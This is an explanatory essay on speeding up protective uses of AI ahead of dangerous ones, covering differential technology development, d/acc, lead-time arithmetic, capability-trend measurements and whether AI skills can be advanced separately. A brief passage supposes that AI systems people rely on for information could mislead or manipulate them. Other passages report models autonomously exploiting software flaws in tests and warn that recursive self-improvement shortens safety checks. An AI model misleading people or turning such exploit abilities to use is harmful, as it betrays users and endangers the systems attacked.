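# Policy levers for speeding up the protective uses of AI ahead of the dangerous ones

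## What it means to speed up the protective uses of AI

A general artificial intelligence (AI) system can be used for many different tasks. A model that reads and writes computer code can help either a hospital or a criminal find the weak points in the hospital's software. A protective application is a use of AI that helps people foresee serious risks, agree on what to do about them or defend against them, including risks that AI itself creates. Speeding up a protective application means getting a working version into use sooner among the people who need it, if possible before the matching danger arrives.

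Governments, charitable funders and AI companies can try to speed up the protective uses of AI by paying for data or research, providing cheap computing power, buying finished tools, or giving defenders a powerful new model before anyone else gets it. The reasoning behind these efforts is about two decades older than current AI systems, and its first examples came from nanotechnology and biological weapons.

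### Origins of the idea

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for his proposal to slow dangerous technologies and hasten beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He thought that if a technology is feasible, promises large profits and needs neither rare materials nor big factories, somebody will probably develop it even if others ban it. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but not for a self-replicating machine that could wreck the biosphere after a single release. People can still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and sometimes in which order. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

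Twenty years later a group of researchers, most of them at Oxford, tried to make the concept usable for research funders and regulators. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) cited the advance of low-emission technologies as a precedent and described three kinds of technology worth bringing forward. A defensive technology protects against harm from another technology, a safety technology makes the risky technology itself less harmful, and a substitute does the same job at lower risk. The approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change how soon it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible, and they presented the approach as one perspective among several, to be used alongside wider governance of innovation. An early version of *Differential technology development* called it a "responsible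 innovation principle", the revised preprint softened this to a "consideration", and the peer-reviewed article, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), gave it a new name.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, brought the idea to a wider public in a November 2023 essay and added a political condition to it. He called his version d/acc, where "acc" is short for acceleration and "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential (quoted in Michael Nielsen, 2023, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*). Buterin disliked plans to save the world by giving a small group extreme power and hoping for the best. His follow-up, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), restated the aim as building technologies that tilt the attack-defense balance toward defense, without handing more power to central authorities.

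That condition changes which technologies qualify. Bostrom and Buterin evidently accept the same principle but disagree about what to accelerate. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because it makes rules easier to enforce, whereas Buterin warns that centralised safety could lead to a world of compulsory monitoring devices. Bostrom also wanted superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to come early, despite its own dangers, because it could advise on policy and hasten defences against nanotechnology. Buterin sees it as the main reason for caution.

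Bostrom had stressed both accelerating defence and slowing offence. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an essay on what makes a technology defensive, notes that def/acc, a common variant of Buterin's label, puts more weight on accelerating defence.

In March 2025 Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt applied the idea to particular uses of AI in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Vaintrob explained their choice in a podcast by distinguishing four ways to influence AI. People can try to speed up or slow down its paradigms, meaning the basic ways in which developers build it, or they can try to speed up or slow down its applications. Vaintrob described her own work as speeding up applications. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) calls this "differential application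 development", which means accelerating beneficial uses without trying to reshape the underlying technology. It is narrower than d/acc because it deals only with AI and concentrates on threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. It also lacks Buterin's requirement that power stay dispersed.

### Three groups of protective application

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt sort the most promising uses into three groups. One is epistemic applications, which help people understand what is happening and what may come next. For example, Vaintrob suggests an application that would grade pundits' past statements and publish each one's track record, so that readers know whose forecasts to take seriously.

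Coordination-enabling applications help groups find and keep agreements that leave everyone better off. Negotiators today can manage only a few rounds of proposals, and they often limit the number of parties because each round takes so much effort. Vaintrob imagines giving every party an AI delegate that has been told the party's preferences and what that party is willing to disclose. The delegates would try out a very large number of possible deals among themselves and bring the best to the human representatives to accept or refuse.

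Risk-targeted applications each address one specific danger. One example is a monitoring system that detects the spread of a threatening virus early enough for health authorities to contain it. Vaintrob calls this group "slightly the cop-out cluster" because it includes automated AI safety research, information security and almost anything else aimed at a named risk. The division still makes sense, because people facing a threat have to identify it, agree on a response and carry it out.

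### The parts of an AI application

A protective application contains much more than an AI model, and policymakers can work on the other parts. A hypothetical example from the risk-targeted group is a tool that finds and repairs flaws in software.

The tool begins with a base model, a general AI model that developers can build many applications on. It has been trained on vast amounts of text and code, so it can explain what a piece of a program does and make a fair guess at where the mistakes are. The tool's builders then collect past flaws, storing for each one the faulty code, the repair an engineer wrote and a test that distinguishes the two. They use this collection for post-training, which is further training after the main run to improve or restrict particular behaviour. The model attempts thousands of repairs, and the training process rewards an attempt only if the flaw disappears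 and the rest of the program still works. At this stage the developers might also train the model to refuse requests for a working attack. They hold back some of the flaws to measure how well the model does on flaws that were not in its training data.

The scaffolding is the ordinary software around the model that turns it into a working application. Here it fetches a program, splits it into pieces and passes each piece to the model. When the model flags a suspected flaw, the scaffolding runs the program in a sealed-off environment to check whether the flaw is real, prompts the model for a repair, runs the tests and discards repairs that fail. Every run of the tool uses computing power, or compute. A large program may need many thousands of attempts, and an organisation that can pay for only a tenth of them will leave most of its code unexamined.

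The interface is the part that people see, and a good one would give the engineer who maintains the program a short explanation, a proposed change and a test that demonstrates the problem, rather than several hundred unranked warnings that the engineer would soon stop reading. Two sets of users then have to act. The maintainer has to trust the repair enough to accept it, and every hospital, bank or ministry that runs the program has to install the update. Until they do, the flaw remains open on their machines, and attackers may even learn where to look from the published repair.

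A capable base model therefore makes a hospital safer only after two delays. The build lag is the time from when a model can support an application to when a working version exists. The adoption lag is the time from then until the people who need it are using it. Better data, post-training and scaffolding shorten the build lag, while a better interface and better-prepared users shorten the adoption lag. Compute can affect both, because builders need it for development and users need it to run the finished tool.

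### The levers and what they act on

Markets will shorten some of these delays without help, because a company that sells a good security tool makes money. They are less reliable when the benefit goes to everybody. Nielsen points out that safety and security are often like public goods, which markets undersupply, and that the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. He also criticizes d/acc for not explaining how to make safety more profitable. The levers in the table are partial answers to that question, and each acts on different parts of an application.

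| Lever | What it involves | Parts it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Data and evaluation | Collecting examples of good and bad work; building benchmarks, which are standard tests with a score | Data and, through it, post-training |
| Funding | Push funding pays for work in advance, as grants do; pull funding pays for results, through prizes or promises to buy | Any part, depending on what the funder pays for |
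| Subsidised computing power | Giving or discounting compute for protective work | Compute for running the tool and for post-training |
| Government purchasing and removal of barriers | Buying tools for public bodies; changing the rules and habits that keep them out | Users and interface |
| Company product choices | Deciding which abilities to train for and which features to ship | Post-training, scaffolding and interface |
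| Early access | Letting vetted defenders use a capable or less restricted model before others can | Users, by changing who can build on the base model and when |

The best lever depends on what is holding the application back. If the imagined repair tool already works well but maintainers ignore it, another dataset will do little good. Where data is the obstacle, Forethought suggests that a prize for better benchmarks may achieve more than collecting the data by hand, because a good benchmark gives developers a target and can supply an automatic training signal. Scaffolding written for one generation of models may be useless with the next, but it can still be worth writing if the improvement comes during a critical period.

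None of these levers is meant to improve the base model, because a better one would help attackers as well as defenders. The main doubt about this approach is that applications may depend so heavily on the base model that the protective and dangerous ones mature together.

### Speeding up compared with slowing down

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give two reasons for concentrating on acceleration. The first is that it is easier, because technology can advance without consensus. A group that wants a protective tool sooner can start building it, whereas if campaigners persuade one investor to abandon a profitable line of work, another can take it up. The second, in Forethought's view, is that acceleration is more cooperative. Many people are sincerely trying to advance powerful technologies, and delaying them has real downsides, so efforts to slow things down make opponents, while hardly anyone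 will campaign against earlier detection of epidemics.

The first reason fits some levers better than others. A small team can assemble a dataset or a prototype on its own, but it cannot give itself early access to an unreleased model or place a government order. Forethought itself describes allocating compute as a matter of winning over company leaders, governments and other influential actors. People who are wrong about what is protective can also act alone. As for the second reason, people agree more about protection against viruses than about protection against other people. *Beyond Defensive Technology* gives the example of research that makes AI models resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions. This research keeps criminals from misusing a model, but it would equally keep dissidents from disabling the model that a dictator uses to watch them.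 Forethought also warns that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain and hold power.

Slowing down may also be more feasible than the argument implies. Nielsen, who is uneasy about slowing technology, observes that societies have been quite good at giving up dangerous products even when large industries depended on them, such as asbestos, DDT and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Buterin counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far, though he doubts that such restraint can last forever. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt keep slowing down in the portfolio, but consider it less promising and less neglected than acceleration.

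A more basic reply is that speeding up protection does not remove the danger. The repair tool does not change any attacker's abilities, and it lowers the risk only if it works well enough and reaches enough of the vulnerable machines in time. For some threats there may be no adequate defence to accelerate. Nielsen's main reservation about d/acc concerns "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could threaten civilisation and that anyone could easily make once they knew how. He argues that if such recipes exist, the only sensible protection is not to discover them, and building defences does not address that. Acceleration can also add to the danger if it speeds up AI progress in general. Forethought considers this effect very small for something like negotiation software but potentially significant for tools that automate research, where it would weigh the effect against the benefit.

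Buterin called a version of this reply the most compelling criticism of his first essay. Critics said people could build all the defences he described if they had fifty years, but powerful AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, so someone also had to slow the dangerous work. In 2025 he proposed two ways to do that. The first was legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI that causes harm, and possibly for the owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. The second, if something stronger proved necessary, was the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, for instance through industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies sign off every week. He described both as stopgaps, because in about five years a laptop will probably be able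 to do whatever a supercomputer can do today. In his view, a pause is worthwhile only if people use the time to build the defences.

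## How a small gain in time could lower risk, and when it would not

Forethought accepts that giving any one application a strong and lasting boost will be hard, so the case for trying rests mostly on gains of a few months. Whether a few months lower the risk depends on how quickly attackers work, how fast AI is improving, and whether the application would have arrived just as soon without help.

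### Lead time

A protective application comes into use on the date when defenders have a capable enough model, plus the build lag, plus the adoption lag. The danger has a date of its own, because attackers also have to build something with the model and put it to use. Lead time is the difference between the two:

*lead time = date the danger becomes usable − date the protection is in use*

Suppose, for illustration, that a model able to find and exploit software flaws reaches everyone in month 0. Attackers need one month to build an attack tool and two more to deploy it, so the attack tool is usable in month 3. Defenders need three months to build a repair tool and another nine to get it into the hospitals, banks and ministries that run the vulnerable programs, so the repair tool is in use in month 12. The lead time is −9 months. The table adds three interventions cumulatively, again with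 invented numbers.

| Illustrative step | Protection in use | Danger usable | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Month 12 | Month 3 | −9 months |
| Data and funding cut the defenders' build lag from 3 months to 1 | Month 10 | Month 3 | −7 months |
| Government purchasing cuts their adoption lag from 9 months to 5 | Month 6 | Month 3 | −3 months |
| Defenders get the model 5 months before everyone else | Month 1 | Month 3 | +2 months |

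Data, funding and purchasing recover six of the nine missing months, which still leaves the attackers three months ahead. Giving defenders access to the model five months early closes the remaining gap because the two sides then start at different times, but early access alone would leave the attackers four months ahead. The five months count in full only if defenders may use them to distribute the finished tool as well as to build it, and the company that owns the model decides how long the head start lasts.

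When everyone gets the model at once, changing its release date does not by itself change the lead time. Releasing it half a year later would still leave a lead time of −9 months, unless defenders used the delay for work that does not require the model, such as collecting past flaws or simplifying the rules for buying software. An intervention can also help attackers. If the defenders publish their dataset and it saves attackers half a month, the defenders lose half a month of their gain.

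Shortening a negative lead time can lower risk even if the protection still arrives after the danger. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a disastrous attack in each month when the danger is usable and the protection is not yet in place. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent, over nine months, and about 14 per cent over three. This assumes that attacks come at random. If a group is waiting to strike on the first day its tool works, cutting the gap from nine months to three would not stop it, and only a positive lead time would help.

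Protection also arrives gradually, so what matters is when enough of the vulnerable machines have been fixed. Some hospitals install an update within a week and others take a year, and attackers can concentrate on those that are late.

### How far AI advances in three months

Models keep improving while defenders distribute their tools. If attackers take three months to start using each new model and defenders take twelve, the attackers in month 12 will be using a model from month 9, while the newly installed repair tool runs on the model from month 0. Defenders who are nine months late therefore also rely on a model nine months older than the attackers' model, unless the tool's builders can swap a newer one into the existing scaffolding.

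The usual measure of how much better a newer model is is its 50 per cent time horizon, a metric from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, to establish how long each one takes a person. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human task time. The time horizon is the human task time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon has roughly even odds of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model itself usually finishes several times faster.

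If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. With a doubling time of four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months and about 4.8 in nine. In the example, data, funding and purchasing would reduce the attackers' advantage in task length from a factor of 4.8 to 1.7, even before early access. If the horizon doubled only every two years, the original nine-month delay would have given attackers an advantage of only a factor of 1.3, and there would be much less reason to hurry.

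Measured doubling times are now close to four months. METR's first dataset, released in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later calculated from METR's results that the 80 per cent horizon, a stricter version of the same measure, had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI's own tests are closer to the repair-tool example because they require models to find and exploit security weaknesses. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the estimated doubling time for these tasks falls from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either estimate predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

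The tests can no longer reliably measure the best models. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks on that page. When it enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. AISI has six cyber tasks that long, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. Without that limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

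For lead time, though, the rate of improvement matters more than the exact horizon, and researchers know the rate better. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons themselves. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time.

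The gain in ability needed to multiply task length by a given factor can depend on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for an AI rises with the time a person needs. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons since late 2024 may come from models passing through this easier range. The relationship is steadier for horizons of several hours, and a factor of 1.7 probably reflects a larger gain in ability there than it did when models were working on ten-minute tasks.

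A more serious doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real research tasks that their models complete with 80 per cent success. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's benchmark. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predicted.

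OpenAI's data nevertheless show rapid improvement at lower levels of reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents working alone succeeded on 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate reached 35 per cent in October, higher than the March rate on tasks half as long. This implies that the length of task agents can complete at that level of success doubled in less than seven months. Even with a doubling time of seven months, that length would grow by a factor of about 1.35 in three months.

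Tests of network attacks are also simpler than real attacks. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts on one and 3 of 10 on the other. But the simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI says its results do not show how models would perform against defended systems. Still, the improvement came from a newer version of the same model, so a danger can arrive earlier without a company announcing anything new.

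Progress is also uneven across kinds of work, which could put some protective applications at a disadvantage. In November 2026 METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tools for forecasting or negotiation depend heavily on judgment, whereas an attacker can check automatically whether an attack on a program has worked. Models may therefore be able to support such attacks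 well before they can support forecasting or negotiation tools, and defenders would start late even if everyone got each model on the same day.

### Why the gain may disappear

The example so far treats every saved month as a result of the intervention. But the gain that matters to a funder is counterfactual acceleration, meaning how much earlier the application arrives than it would have anyway. If a security company would have assembled the same dataset by the same date, the defenders' build lag would have fallen to one month without the funder, whose actual gain would be zero rather than two months. Forethought expects market forces to fill many of the best opportunities, and suggests looking for applications that the market rewards poorly.

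A donor who funds an application first may still drive others away. A company that had planned to put ten engineers on repair tools might see that a donor has already paid for one and move the engineers to another product. Development would eventually return to its earlier course unless the donor kept paying. Forethought responds that the market may take a year or two to adjust, though it has no measurement to support this. Even a one-year delay would be long enough in the example, where the defenders need only twelve months without any help. Funding can also attract companies if a successful prototype shows them that people want the product.

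Later automation can also limit how much time early work gains. Engineers might spend three months preparing a dataset that an AI system could produce in a day a year later. Their work would then have gained less than a year, whatever it cost. Forethought recommends investing in work that will be automated more slowly, such as tasks that need human input or biological experiments that cannot be hurried. Getting a ministry to approve a purchase or a maintainer to trust a repair probably also qualifies. This is a reason to work on adoption lags, which are also the largest part of the defenders' delay in the example.

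New models can also make the work useless. Deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, did this to earlier translation software. Forethought therefore prefers projects that bring benefits soon, and favours good datasets over scaffolding for a particular model. These two preferences can conflict. A dataset may remain useful after a change of model, but a later model may also be able to produce one cheaply. Rapid progress makes each month of lead time more valuable, but it also shortens the useful life of whatever the funder paid for.

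A temporary gain can still be worth having if it comes at a critical moment. Suppose the repair tool arrives two months early, just as a model that can exploit the flaws becomes public. Every hospital might have had an equally good tool a year later anyway, but the early version would have prevented attacks in the meantime. The same two months would achieve nothing if attackers had no new abilities during that time. The critical moment is hard to predict. AISI estimated its trend in February 2026, and by May models had already gone well beyond it.

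A gain can also last longer if it compounds. Early users of the repair tool might report bad repairs, which the builders could add to the training data. The better tool would then attract more users and more reports. Forethought thinks this could keep an application ahead until a critical moment, though it does not expect the effect to continue forever. Compounding is more plausible when a tool learns from its users than when a one-off grant helps finish a product that companies were already building.

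### Changing the order of AI's early effects

Several such gains might together change which of AI's large effects on society comes first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) starts from three imagined futures. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI changes the world only modestly until a breakthrough causes AI systems to improve very rapidly, and today's institutions suddenly face superintelligence. In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents first transform business and research, so people learn to manage them by trial and error, although many lose their jobs and governments struggle to keep up. In an "epistemics first" future, AI first becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, so they understand later dangers better when those arrive.

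Early changes affect who has power, what people believe about AI and which tools they have for dealing with the next change. Forethought argues that people may be able to influence the order of these changes, since it depends partly on where they invest and which technologies they adopt. If a silent intelligence explosion is fairly likely but not inevitable, speeding up tools for understanding and coordination could make it less likely that superintelligence arrives in an unprepared world. This argument holds only if those tools do little to speed up AI research.

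Forethought also thinks that people today have more influence over early changes than over later ones, because they can predict the near future better and because later researchers, perhaps with huge amounts of AI labour, can work on later problems. Getting tools for understanding first would not be enough, because AI systems that people rely on for information could also mislead or manipulate them. Forethought would therefore work both on measuring which of these tools deserve trust and on getting people to use them.

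The plan depends on people adopting the tools quickly. About a billion people were using chatbots every week roughly three years after ChatGPT appeared, according to the notes to Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, a newsletter version of the essay. Some tools do not need many direct users. Journalists could consult an automated forecast and pass it on to their readers, much as weather forecasters use satellite data, and spam filters reach people through the email services they already have. These are good reasons to doubt that adoption must take decades, but they are less reassuring about hospitals and ministries, which often have to approve, buy and test software before anyone can use it.

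### The view that there will not be enough time

Forethought is unconvinced by the opposing view that AI research will accelerate so sharply that most protective applications will arrive too late, because current systems already seem close to supporting major changes and technology rarely advances in large jumps. Supporters of the opposing view also argue that each person's preparation for a sudden jump would count for more because few others will have prepared. Forethought replies that the measures proposed for that situation often seem weak, though it calls this a subjective judgment.

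New evidence for the opposing view came in November 2026, when METR reported on 11 weeks of research into Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* why this could build on itself. If a model does more of the research, the next model arrives sooner and does still more, and each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps to build its successor. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement,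 in which AI systems develop better AI systems, less than a year away, though he allows that bottlenecks or mistaken estimates could delay it.

Faster research would make the delays in the worked example more dangerous even if the number of months stayed the same. If task length doubled every two months instead of every four, it would grow by a factor of 2.8 during a three-month delay and about 23 during a nine-month delay. Better AI would also help both sides write software faster. But even if both could build their tools instantly, the attackers would still need two months to deploy theirs, and the defenders would need nine months to get hospitals and ministries to adopt theirs. The defenders would still be seven months behind, during which task length would grow by a factor of about 11.

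The evidence for this acceleration is hard to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. People still do much of the work. Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, and OpenAI's agents succeed in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25 per cent of attempts to write the code that serves a finished model.

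The evidence points more to a rapid but gradual acceleration than to a sudden jump. The change that METR measured took a year, during which AI was already having visible effects elsewhere. AISI, for example, says that defenders have reported significant advances in finding software flaws. This makes it less likely that an intelligence explosion would go completely unnoticed, but it does not leave much time. A tool that needs a year to reach its users is a poor choice if the critical moment may be only a year away.

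Applications with a few well-prepared users could still arrive in time. For a silent intelligence explosion, Forethought prioritizes preparing to automate AI safety research. The main users of that research would be AI companies, which can adopt a new tool faster than thousands of hospitals can. A tool for negotiating agreements between governments would probably take much longer to adopt, because each government would have to trust it first.

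## Whether uses that share one model can be sped up separately

In the worked example, funders could shorten the defenders' delays without shortening the attackers'. That may not be possible. Suppose skill at every task rises with the base model, so that a model good enough to forecast wars is also good enough to help design a virus. Suppose too that post-training and scaffolding add little, because the next general model does better without them. A government could then make the model arrive sooner or later, but it could not change the order in which its uses become possible. Funding for protective applications would either have no effect or speed up the dangerous uses too.

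### How far test scores move together

A single number predicts most of a model's test scores. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α* that reflects how widely its questions vary in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out the formula:

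*predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

A model whose capability *C* equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and a stronger model should score more. The formula has no term for being good at mathematics but bad at programming, so two models with the same *C* get the same prediction on every test. If most models were specialists, these predictions would often be wrong. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that they match the real scores very well.

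Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then finds further sums that capture what remains. It does not assume in advance that there is a single underlying ability. In Epoch AI's data, the first sum captures about half the variation. Its largest weights are all positive, between 0.19 and 0.30, so a model that does well on difficult science questions also tends to do well at programming and competition mathematics. One further sum is borderline significant, and the rest look like noise.

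Benchmarks also rank models in similar orders. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything, which makes any two tests agree. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured how much agreement remains among models of the same age, using the scores of 96 versions of recent models on all 12 benchmarks of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. One general factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation that the benchmarks shared. After Zhu adjusted for release dates, its share fell to 59.6 per cent, though the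 sample was so small that the fall could have been due to chance.

Zhu also tried to predict each model's results on four tests that imitate paid work from its results on the other benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variation. Allowing for three separate factors raised this to 81 per cent, though the simple average did better under some statistical methods. Specialisation may therefore explain a little that the general factor does not, but not much on these tests.

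Other analyses mostly agree. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75 per cent of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks to one factor, although its data come from the same company as Zhu's. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) finds that most academic subjects draw on nearly the same trait, but that college mathematics and physics are somewhat distinct.

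High correlations between scores do not prove that a single ability lies behind them all. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same results. In a "deep" world, developers can improve only a single underlying ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one separately. The doubt about whether uses can be sped up separately applies only in the deep world. In the contingent world, a skill would fall behind if a developer stopped paying for it, and a funder could speed up progress on a neglected skill by paying for it.

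Developers' spending gives some support to the contingent view. Epoch AI notes that they invest heavily in training material for particular industries, which they would have little reason to do if general progress produced the same skills anyway. This is weak evidence, because training on one industry's tasks may also improve performance on others. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data, rather than new algorithms, may account for most of the progress in AI software. If so, developers could steer what models become good at by choosing their training data, though the estimates of software progress are very uncertain.

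The benchmarks are also a narrow sample. Twelve of them carry 80 per cent of the weight in Epoch AI's general component. These twelve test subjects such as mathematics, programming and science, and none tests forecasting or negotiation. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that the models influence which benchmarks people build, so part of the common pattern may come from how people measure AI. The scores show that the best-measured skills have risen together, but they provide much less evidence about the skills that many protective applications need.

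### What specialised work has gained

Anthropic's Claude models show that a specialised profile can last. The models at one end of the borderline component in Epoch AI's data were Claude models, which did well at multi-step computer tasks and poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI took this as a sign of Anthropic's priorities. Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) confirms that the programming advantage has persisted through most generations. The weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored within one point of their general level.

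A specialised lead of five points on Epoch AI's index would be worth roughly three to four months of general progress. This estimate is based on the index's scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, which came out a little over a year later. The case for acceleration mostly depends on gains of this size. However, the index cannot show whether one skill is improving faster than the others over several years, because Epoch AI scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace.

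*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found much more room for specialisation. It divided performance into eight skills, and for seven of them suitable training mattered more than model size. Small models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), often scored highest. But Zhu notes that the number of separate skills a study finds depends as much on its rule for counting them as on its data. The analysis also includes models, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, that are now several generations old.

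General models have overtaken specialised ones before. Epoch AI recalls that early large language models, trained to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, beat specialised systems at one language task after another. A stronger general model can also outweigh the advantage of special scaffolding. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether models could turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Claude Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases with the standard scaffold. The only other model to gain full control did so in 2 cases, and it needed a proprietary scaffold.

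That comparison shows how small a scaffold's contribution can look beside a new model's, but not how long the scaffold would have kept its owner ahead. On a larger test, with 898 flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times and Mythos Preview 157 times, and the two models were only about two months apart. A tool that took three months to build around the older model would have been out of date before it was finished, unless its builders could move it to the new one.

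This pattern supports the advice to funders in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), which is to take account of the "bitter lesson" that methods that use more computing power tend to outperform methods that encode human expertise. A hand-written list of forecasting steps will probably be obsolete once the next model arrives, while a system that automatically generates forecasting questions and checks the answers becomes more useful as computing power gets cheaper. Even a short-lived project may leave behind people who know how to improve the next model quickly.

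### Whether anyone trained for the cyber skills

A large jump in AI's cyber capabilities seems to have come without a deliberate attempt to produce it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cyber benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for these capabilities and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

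This is the company's own account, but it is plausible and partly supports the doubt. Anthropic had been improving its models' programming for years, and writing an attack is a kind of programming. The jump is good evidence that progress in one skill can improve a closely related one, but much weaker evidence that making a model better at programming also makes it better at virology or negotiation.

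When Anthropic later trained Opus 4.7, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, and it describes the model as a notable improvement in advanced software engineering. The announcement gives no measure of how much cyber skill the training removed, but a good deal evidently remained. In a test on smart contracts (programs that control cryptocurrency), Cheng and colleagues found one contract that only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview could exploit.

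### Advancing one domain over another

People who say that AI skills cannot be separated may mean that nobody can advance forecasting ahead of virology, or that nobody can advance repairing software flaws ahead of exploiting them. The first claim is much easier to doubt.

Forethought proposes improving AI's ability to understand and predict the world ahead of its ability to build new technologies. Understanding includes forecasting, policy development and philosophy, while building includes programming, AI research, biological research and robotics. Forethought gives four reasons to think that different methods would improve the two abilities. People who build a technology usually find out sooner whether it works, and they can more often use precise mathematical models. They can also divide the work into specialised parts, whereas a forecaster has to combine messy evidence from many fields.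 Political bias is usually a bigger problem in policy than in engineering. Forethought admits that all four reasons have exceptions.

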